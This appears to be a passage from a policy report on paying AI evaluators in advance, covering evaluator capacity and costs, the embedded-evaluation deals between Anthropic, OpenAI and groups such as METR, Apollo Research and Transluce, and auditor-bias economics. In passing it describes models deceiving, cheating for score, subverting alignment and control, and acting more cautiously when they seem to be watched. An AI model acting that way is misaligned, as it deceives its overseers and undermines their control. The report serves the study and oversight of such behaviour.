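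An evaluator can't put just any free employee on an assessment. At the highest of METR's six levels of confidentiality, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it and when the tests will happen, and they discuss it only by codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). These rules are sensible, but they make it harder to cover for someone who falls ill or to borrow a colleague for a week. An evaluator with ten free people may be able to use only three of them on a particular model at short notice.

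Security also takes money and staff that could go into testing. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it regarded both as near misses and increased its spending on security. A new evaluator would need similar defences before a developer could reasonably let it see an unreleased model.

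Some work also requires government clearance. Anthropic, for instance, asked the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess whether its models could help people build nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Offering more money can't quickly increase the number of people with that clearance.

### The price of computing

METR's proposal for alignment assessments, published on 14 October 2026, gives the most detailed cost figures. These assessments examine whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR reported using about $400,000 in API credits (payment for running a company's models) over six days, and estimated that a two-month assessment would need over $10 million.

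These are large sums compared with wages. Three specialists who each charged $400 an hour, the ordinary rate for cybersecurity incidents, would cost $57,600 for six eight-hour days. The computing cost about seven times as much. At the same daily rate, 60 days of computing would cost $4 million. METR's estimate for two months is well above that, so METR evidently expects a longer assessment to be more intensive too.

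METR's $71 million would pay for seven such assessments at $10 million each, and nothing else. Assessing each of the accord's signatories once would cost at least $60 million. The free tokens that METR accepts from developers would reduce the bill, but they also let the company being assessed control one of the most expensive inputs. If the company supplies $1 million of credits for an assessment that needs $10 million, the evaluator's staff could be available for the full two months but run out of computing after about a week.

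### Three releases and two teams

Suppose an evaluator has two teams, and each can do one four-week assessment at a time. Developers A, B and C all hand over new models on 1 June and want results four weeks later. Two get their results on time, while the third has to wait for a free team and gets its results four weeks late. If nobody has a reservation, the evaluator chooses who waits by lottery, so each developer has a one-in-three chance of the delay.

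| Who has reserved a place | A's average delay | B's average delay | C's average delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1⅓ weeks | 1⅓ weeks | 1⅓ weeks | 4 weeks |
| A | None | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| A and B | None | None | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Anyone, if the evaluator has a third team | None | None | None | None |

A's retainer is valuable to A because it removes the risk of waiting, but it doesn't shorten the queue. B and C now have an even chance of a four-week delay, and if B reserves too, C will certainly be late. If C also buys a retainer, the evaluator has sold three places but can provide only two. A clause like NCC Group's, which suspends the guarantee when demand surges, would leave all three AI developers with roughly the same risk of delay they had before buying retainers.

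C may not wait, either. The accord doesn't require the audit to come before the release, so C could release its model in July with no outside assessment, and the public would get none instead of a late one. If C has signed the European code, it may be able to argue that it searched for an evaluator and failed to find one.

A retainer gives priority to whichever developer paid for it, so a minor update from developer A could be evaluated before a model from developer C that is much better at hacking and should go first. The EU's cybersecurity reserve, by contrast, ranks requests partly by how severe the incident is. A retainer could still produce the right order if the developer that reserves in January happens to have the most worrying model, but the payment doesn't ensure this.

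#### When the money adds a team

The delay disappears if the retainers pay for a third team. Suppose a team of five costs $1.5 million a year. The $100,000 availability fee from the earlier comparison of contracts would cover a third of the cost of one member, so it would buy A a place in the queue but add little capacity. If each of the three developers paid $500,000, the retainers would cover the whole team.

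A third team would look wasteful on an annual budget. If all three developers release a model every quarter, always in the same month, they need 12 assessments a year, or 48 weeks of a team's time. The evaluator's two teams have 104 weeks available, so they are busy less than half the time, yet one developer's assessment is late every quarter. With three teams, each would be busy for only 16 weeks a year, although it could do research in the other 36. Availability fees exist to pay for this kind of spare capacity, and the need for it is the best argument for using them here.

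The money also has to arrive early enough for the evaluator to find people, train them and satisfy the developer's security requirements. A fee paid in January leaves five months for this. The evaluator also has to hire people who were not already evaluating models. The field is so small that an evaluator that hires quickly may take staff from another evaluator, which moves C's delay to the other evaluator's clients. Hiring from developers does increase the supply of evaluation staff. Curi mentions one Anthropic employee who left to work at METR.

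Advance notice can help even if the evaluator hires no one. If the evaluator tells C in January that June is full, C might deliver its model in May, delay its release until July or find another evaluator. A booking calendar would provide this notice at almost no cost, though developers might book places they didn't need if cancelling were free. A modest fee would discourage this.

### Reasons not to reserve

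Retainers could give the best evaluators to the developers with the most money. The six accord companies can easily afford a $500,000 fee, but a university group or a small company releasing an open model might not be able to. Governments could also find that the people they wanted to consult had no free weeks.

An evaluator's work can become concentrated on a few companies even when they pay it nothing. From October 2025 to early November 2026, METR listed ten reviews or tests of particular companies' models, safety reports or monitoring. Seven were for Anthropic, three for OpenAI, and none for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX. The list leaves out some of METR's work, including its risk report covering several companies. METR also can't do this kind of examination unless the company cooperates, so the numbers may reflect which companies were willing. But if those same companies could also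 reserve METR's time, a developer that became willing later might find that METR had no time left.

The other objection is that more evaluators would not help much. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and described a field in which developers restrict access because of security worries and evaluators lack the information they need. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report is a good example. Its three contributors worked only from the report itself, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the result "relatively lightweight". Ten more reviewers could have read the same document more carefully, but they still could not have checked it against the company's records.

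A lack of good methods may be an even tighter limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Krywko reports a related finding from August by the nonprofit Transluce that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to, and were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve this. Reserving more hours of testing won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing, although an evaluator could use quiet months to develop better tests.

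These figures suggest that specialists in loss of control are scarce enough for a developer to want to reserve them, especially just before a release, but they don't measure waiting times, so they can't show how often a developer has to queue. The fee benefits people other than the developer mainly if it pays for staff the evaluator would not otherwise have. Even a well-staffed evaluator depends on the developer's own employees. Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they primarily need access to people. A developer that books an evaluator for June would also have to keep some of its engineers free to answer questions, when they are probably busy getting the model ready.

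## What have AI developers and evaluators agreed so far?

No AI developer has publicly confirmed that it pays an evaluator in advance. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both made agreements that give them outside evaluators for weeks, months or years at a time, and one involves a very large sum. How close each agreement comes to a retainer depends on who pays, how long it lasts, who sets the scope, who grants access, who controls publication and how it can end. The companies and their evaluators have disclosed a fair amount about access and publication, less about money, and almost nothing about ending an agreement early.

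### OpenAI's on-call pool

In September 2023 OpenAI invited experts in fields including chemistry, law and cybersecurity to join its Red Teaming Network. It had previously recruited outside testers separately before major releases. The network gave it a standing list of people it could call on at any stage of a model's development. Not every member would work on every model, and some might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

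OpenAI promised to pay members for the projects they took part in, but not for membership itself. It chose the projects, picked the members for each one and supplied the models. Members could still publish their own research, but their work for OpenAI was often covered by a non-disclosure agreement, which let the company decide what the public learned from it. OpenAI has not disclosed the terms for ending a membership.

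OpenAI's network was much like Mandiant's "no-cost retainer", in which a client agrees to terms in advance and pays nothing until it needs help. It was looser, though, because members didn't promise to be available. If OpenAI needed a virologist, it could contact every virologist on the list, but there was no guarantee that any would be free. Such a network is a reasonable way to find individual experts quickly, but the company can't use it to reserve a whole team for a month. OpenAI described the network as a complement to third-party audits, so it wasn't presenting the members as auditors.

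### Anthropic and Accenture

Three years later, developers began to offer evaluators a place inside the company. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

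On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as a partner in this plan. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

#### Is any of the money prepaid?

Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described each company as committing at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said only that each company "expects to invest" that much in building capacity. The $2 billion is therefore a forecast of the two companies' combined spending, and it doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

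Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but is paying because neither source exists yet. Neither Anthropic nor the evaluator has published a payment schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic pays anything in advance.

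If Anthropic paid Accenture every January to keep a team ready and decided later what the team would test, that would be a retainer, probably the largest in the field. Monthly payments for tests that Accenture had already finished would not be a retainer, even if they added up to $1 billion. Some of the money might not go to Accenture, since "building capacity" could include Anthropic's own spending on secure workspaces or computing for the evaluators.

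Even without those details, the scale is unusual. Anthropic's share averages $200 million a year, compared with £66 million for the British AI Security Institute. If all of it went to specialists at $400 an hour, it would pay for 500,000 hours a year, or nearly 280 people working full-time. Brundage and colleagues thought the field had only a few hundred people in January. But computing would take a large part of the budget, so the money would pay for far fewer people.

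Accenture's own $1 billion is harder to fit into a retainer, in which the client normally pays for the supplier's spare capacity. Here Accenture, the supplier, also expects to invest in capacity, and presumably hopes to recover the money from later work for Anthropic or other developers. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors liked the idea.

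#### An evaluator that is also a customer

Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important customers. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership to sell AI services to large businesses. Anthropic said Accenture would train about 30,000 staff to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and give tens of thousands of developers access to Claude Code, a programming tool. Amodei called this the largest deployment of Claude Code yet. The companies also agreed to invest jointly in a centre for designing new Claude products and to create a business group inside Accenture devoted to Anthropic's technology.

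Accenture pays Anthropic for software, Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations, and both hope to earn more from selling Claude to other companies. A harsh report on Claude's safety from Faculty, Accenture's subsidiary, could make Claude harder for Accenture to sell. Accenture has not disclosed whether it has separated the evaluators from the staff who sell Claude.

Anthropic intends the evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to talk to staff directly. In September it acknowledged that many details of embedded evaluation were still being worked out, and that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The companies have not disclosed who will choose the tests, who can publish the results or how either company can leave the arrangement.

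### METR at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic offers similar access without a fee. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment staff.

METR's donors pay the team, and Anthropic provides equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's announcement also set out what it looks for in an evaluator, including having no equity in the company being examined and not depending on that company financially or operationally. METR's outside funding helps it meet the financial part of this standard, although it has accepted free use of developers' models.

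The arrangement has no announced end date, and Amodei's essay promised "ongoing" access. METR and Anthropic have not disclosed how they decide what the team will examine. The role Amodei outlined would cover safety commitments, incidents and the whole training process, which is a lot for six people, so somebody has to set priorities. METR would be much more independent if it set them itself than if it worked through a list Anthropic had drawn up.

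#### Redaction without a veto

METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in defined categories. The company says this is because some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

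The categories can be very broad. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. This right covered almost all of METR's evidence, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Anthropic used it to remove most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

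In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. For example, if METR based a conclusion mainly on an internal chart, Anthropic could remove the chart, but METR could still say that important evidence was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

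#### Who can end it?

Gyges argued in September, a month before the METR team's access became public, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it at its own discretion. Neither organisation has since published a notice period or any other limit on Anthropic's power to withdraw access. By contrast, NCC Group's contracts with its cybersecurity clients include a notice period.

Anthropic pays METR no fee, so it would lose no prepayment by ending the arrangement. The main harm would probably be to its reputation, because METR could tell the public that it had lost access, and Anthropic would have to explain why it had abandoned its chief executive's public commitment. That could be a strong deterrent while people are interested, but a weaker one a few years later.

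The terms of Anthropic's agreement with SecureBio are undisclosed. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI chose shorter and narrower agreements. In November 2026 it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The four agreements otherwise differ quite a lot.

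#### Transluce

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published the most complete terms. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will mainly examine the tests that OpenAI uses to find out whether its models deceive people, manipulate them or cheat to get a high score in training, so they will check the models themselves only indirectly.

OpenAI pays no fee to Transluce or its staff, but it covers computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. Going by METR's cost figures, the computing could be worth more than a fee for the staff's time.

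Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what the organisation's staff can access. They can use a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and see the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). They can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe, and they can run some of their own tests.

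Transluce's staff can ask for anything else they need, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Most companies would want to make these checks before letting outsiders see unreleased technology, though a developer could in principle misuse this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access, but its published terms include no similar promise about refused staff.

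Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two limits. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models.

If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests work well on a released model but miss half of the deception in an internal one, it could publish only the first result. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so it could act on the second result.

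The same committee also helps settle disputes. Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI and can then escalate it to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly. This lets Transluce bypass the managers whose work it is examining, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce and OpenAI have not disclosed whether either can stop it sooner. They intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. In its final report, Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. This should make its agreement easier to compare with others.

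#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

The assessment covers four claims: that OpenAI's training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that people or monitoring software could detect it if a model reasoned about subversion. For the first of two planned stages, OpenAI said it would provide selected models (some unreleased), versions saved at different points in training, training data, monitoring systems, tools, computing and conversations with researchers. The amount of any fee is undisclosed.

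Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list questions it could not assess. Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the pilot.

An extra rule covers anything Apollo learns by talking to employees. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't report this on the engineer's word alone. It could look for a gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the shutdown. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how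 it limited the assessment.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which a newcomer could easily pick up. But it makes conversations less useful as evidence when an employee knows about something that OpenAI never wrote down.

#### METR

OpenAI intends to have METR carry out two assessments. The first covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. To do this, METR can question versions of the model from different points in the run and read records of what the model did.

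OpenAI describes a scope that is more favourable to the evaluator here than in its other pilots. METR would set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learned more, within the selected run and the agreed access and resources. Choosing the largest run also gives OpenAI less room to pick one it knows is harmless. But METR can't follow a problem into a different run unless OpenAI agrees.

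The second assessment would test the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, following a similar exercise earlier in the year. OpenAI and METR have agreed to it only preliminarily. METR's donors cover its staff costs, as they do for its work at Anthropic. The two organisations have not disclosed the length of the assessments or the terms for ending them.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire's pilot looks the least like an audit. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

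Mowshowitz thought this seemed a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Helping a developer fix its models is useful, but an outsider checking a particular safety claim would learn more from the other pilots. Goodfire's fee, the length of its engagement and OpenAI's control over what Goodfire publishes are undisclosed.

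### What did Sam Altman promise?

On 12 September, after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. That was more than the November pilots provided. Many safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

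Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Even Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

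OpenAI gave a different account. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the pilots offered "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, and that OpenAI chose these because they matter most for assessing safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The company also said that evaluators could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the approved list, and that it had a process for providing formal statements about things evaluators learned informally.

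These replies reasonably defend a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has provided what Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Mowshowitz accepted that the pilots might satisfy the White House accord, as OpenAI maintained, but noted that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI could still keep that pledge in a later phase, and Transluce's plans for early 2027 suggest that the company may at least move in that direction.

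In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo pointed out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks also come from models that a company uses internally long before releasing them. Seven weeks after publishing this, Apollo accepted a pilot that offered less access than it had asked for, under "scoped rules of access".

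By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what that scope meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was taking the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

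Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the contract. The published descriptions support Apollo on one point, because they cover tests and internal use as well as training. Examining part of one training run seems insufficient to assess whether models attempted subversion during internal use. But OpenAI promised only "selected" models and data for the first stage, and it may consider the remaining questions part of the second. The two sides announced four fairly specific questions in November and within three weeks disagreed about what those questions covered. A retainer that left the questions open would create more room for disagreement.

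### Which of these are retainers?

Accenture's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to a retainer. It has a five-year horizon, the client pays directly, and it includes plans to build capacity before anyone can know which models will be tested. Whether it is actually a retainer depends on the payment schedule, which has not been disclosed.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives the company the availability a client might want from a retainer, without the payment. Anthropic has six people on hand who already know its systems and can start work on a new model without negotiating another contract. METR pays their salaries and can't use them elsewhere while they are busy at Anthropic. Since Anthropic buys nothing in advance, this is better described as a standing access agreement.

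The Red Teaming Network was not a retainer, because OpenAI bought neither work nor availability in advance.

Transluce's and Apollo's pilots are single projects with fixed lengths and subjects. METR has one project planned at OpenAI, and a second may follow. These projects could become a regular series, especially if Transluce returns in 2027, but neither the developers nor the evaluators involved have committed to open-ended work. Goodfire's continuing help with training runs might be a retainer, but outsiders can't tell unless the payment terms are public.

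In the comparison of published terms below, "undisclosed" may mean either that the parties have kept a term private or that they have not yet agreed on it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How long | Who sets the scope | Who grants access | Who controls publication | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network (2023) | OpenAI, for each project | Undisclosed; as little as 5–10 hours' work a year | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, often through non-disclosure agreements | Undisclosed |
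| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic; any prepayment undisclosed | Five-year investment plan; contract length undisclosed | Broad tasks announced; control undisclosed | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Ongoing | Undisclosed | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions; Anthropic has no veto | Undisclosed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Fee undisclosed; OpenAI supplies computing | Four months | Four announced questions; their extent is in dispute | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using employees' statements | After four months; early exit undisclosed |
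| Goodfire at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Main objective announced; control undisclosed | OpenAI | Goodfire will publish some findings; OpenAI's control undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors; payment for computing undisclosed | Undisclosed | METR, within one selected training run | OpenAI | Specific terms undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing | Six weeks | Agreed subject: OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI, which also decides on further requests | Transluce, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models | After six weeks; early exit undisclosed |

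## Does payment in advance by the audited company bias the auditor?

Payment in advance probably biases an auditor slightly less than payment afterwards, but only if the fee is non-refundable, because the audited company can then no longer threaten to withhold it. But the company can still threaten not to rehire the auditor, and economists have mostly traced biased reports to that threat and to companies' freedom to pick a lenient auditor. The payment terms of the largest agreement in the field, between Anthropic and Accenture, are undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure the auditor is under.

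### The threat of losing a client

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo explained how a client can put pressure on an auditor without offering anything like a bribe. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises her argument. The first audit of a client costs the auditor more than later ones because it has to learn how the client works. Auditors competing for the client bid less than the first audit will cost them, a practice known as "low balling", and recover the loss from later fees, which exceed the cost of the work. An auditor that loses the client early never recovers the loss, so the client's freedom to leave puts pressure on the auditor once the first audit is over.

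Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditors learn in this way. But *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence and "lowballing"* derives both low balling and weaker independence from a different assumption, that an auditor and its existing client know more than outsiders about how the cost and quality of future audits will vary. Either way, the auditor expects to profit in later years, and the client can take those profits away. AI evaluators probably do have a lot to learn about each developer, and someone who has spent three months learning Anthropic's internal tools can't use most of that knowledge at OpenAI.

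*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounting system and report it. Fear of losing the client mainly affects reporting. An auditor may also fail to discover a problem because the client kept it out of scope, and no change to the payment would fix that.

DeAngelo's argument about reporting comes down to a comparison. An auditor has a financial reason to soften a report when

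*fall in the probability of renewal* × *value of the future business* > *probability of exposure* × *cost of exposure*

Suppose an AI evaluator makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects the relationship to last five years. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth about $7.6 million today. The evaluator then finds something embarrassing and thinks that reporting it would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%. Reporting would therefore have an expected cost of half of $7.6 million, or $3.8 million. If the evaluator leaves the finding out, there is a 10% chance that someone will expose the omission and it will lose $20 million in business, for an expected cost of $2 million.

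On these numbers, reporting the finding costs the evaluator $1.8 million. Many evaluators would report it anyway because they care about more than money, but it's better not to rely on that.

### How much does prepayment help?

Now suppose the developer has paid for all five years in advance and can neither cancel nor recover the money. It can punish a harsh report only by refusing to renew the contract for years six to ten. Profits from those years are worth about $4.7 million today, so a 50-point fall in the chance of renewal costs the evaluator about $2.4 million. The expected cost of exposure is $2 million, so an honest report would still leave the evaluator worse off, but now by only about $0.4 million. If exposure cost $25 million rather than $20 million, the evaluator would have no financial reason to soften the report.

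The first example left out everything after year five, which makes prepayment look less useful than it is. The table below includes ten years of profit for every contract. The last column gives the chance of exposure above which honesty is cheaper, assuming exposure still costs $20 million.

| Contract | Future profit the developer can withdraw | Expected loss from a harsh report | Chance of exposure needed to outweigh it |
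|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays each year for that year's work | $12.3 million | $6.1 million | 31% |
| Five years prepaid, but refundable and cancellable | $12.3 million | $6.1 million | 31% |
| One year prepaid, with no refund or cancellation | $10.5 million | $5.2 million | 26% |
| Five years prepaid, with no refund or cancellation | $4.7 million | $2.4 million | 12% |

A refundable retainer doesn't reduce the pressure on the evaluator, because a developer that dislikes a report can cancel and take back whatever the evaluator hasn't earned. It might even increase the pressure. If the evaluator hires staff because of the advance and can't find other work for them for six months after a cancellation, it will have to pay their wages for those months as well as lose its profit.

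Cybersecurity retainers usually last a year, and prepaying for that long helps only slightly, even when the developer can't recover the money. The pressure on the evaluator also grows as the contract nears its end. Under the five-year contract, the evaluator has $2.4 million at stake at the start, about $3.4 million with a year to go, and $3.8 million when the developer decides whether to renew. A developer could bring much of this increase forward by opening renewal talks in the second year.

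#### The auditor's other clients

DeAngelo thought an auditor's other clients would help keep it honest. They might leave if they found out it had covered up for a client, so the profits it expects from them serve as a "collateral bond". Large audit firms have more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent than small ones.

Suppose an AI evaluator has several equally valuable clients and would lose all the others if someone exposed a cover-up for one of them. If the chance of exposure is 10% and a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, the evaluator needs five other clients for its expected loss from a cover-up to equal its expected loss from a harsh report. An evaluator whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord would break even. With eleven equal clients, enough to satisfy the accountants' 10% benchmark,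 its expected loss from a cover-up would be twice its expected loss from a harsh report.

All this assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor. If they prefer a lenient one, a harsh report about one developer could frighten off the rest, and the evaluator might lose very little business by covering up a problem. Prepayment by one developer doesn't help here, because the others haven't paid.

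### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and their history provides a good test of whether it matters who pays them. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies selling the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

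While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. This reduced the interest that issuers paid by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why S&P caught up.

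S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, which Jiang and colleagues used as signs that S&P or the issuer had more to gain. This makes an innocent explanation, such as a general change in S&P's methods, less likely.

*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often, which suggests that their higher ratings were not more accurate. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to put pressure on the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these firms' bonds. An AI developer that renewed a retainer every year would have a similarly long relationship with its evaluator, and might learn what the evaluator tends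 to miss.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concludes that investors get a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for ratings than they do under the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies therefore ranked securities in roughly the right order, but this doesn't rule out the inflation that Jiang and colleagues found, because raising every rating by one category would leave the order unchanged.

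Investors who pay for ratings can distort them too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants the high yield of a risky bond benefits from a generous rating. The evidence comes from one agency, but it suggests that raters lean towards the ratings their payers want. An AI evaluator that depended on donors who were very worried about AI might lean towards alarming conclusions.

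### Payment before the rating

A 2008 reform changed when issuers paid rating agencies. Until then, investment banks selling mortgage-backed bonds would show them to all three big agencies and pay only the one they chose. CFO, a publication for finance executives, called this a "free preview", which gave the agencies a reason to be optimistic. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree to charge for their work whether or not the bank hired them to issue a rating. According to The New York Sun's *Cuomo, Wall Street Agree On Mortgage Debt Overhaul*, they would be paid up front. The agreement ran for 42 months and covered only securities based on riskier, non-prime mortgages, according to the Asset Securitization Report's *Rating Agencies Enter Into Cooperation Agreement*.

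*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) analysed the reform with a mathematical model. In the model, an agency examines an investment and gets a signal, which may be wrong, about whether the investment is good or bad. The agency can charge one fee before it does the work and another if the issuer wants to publish the rating. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take every rating at face value.

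An agency that gets a bad signal compares the second fee, which it earns only by giving a good rating, with the expected damage to its reputation. It suffers that damage only if the investment really is bad and then defaults. For example, if the signal is right 90% of the time and a fifth of bad investments default, an agency that gives a good rating anyway has an 18% chance of getting caught. This is DeAngelo's comparison, with the second fee in place of the future business. When issuers pay everything up front, the agency gains nothing from a false rating, so it reports what it found.

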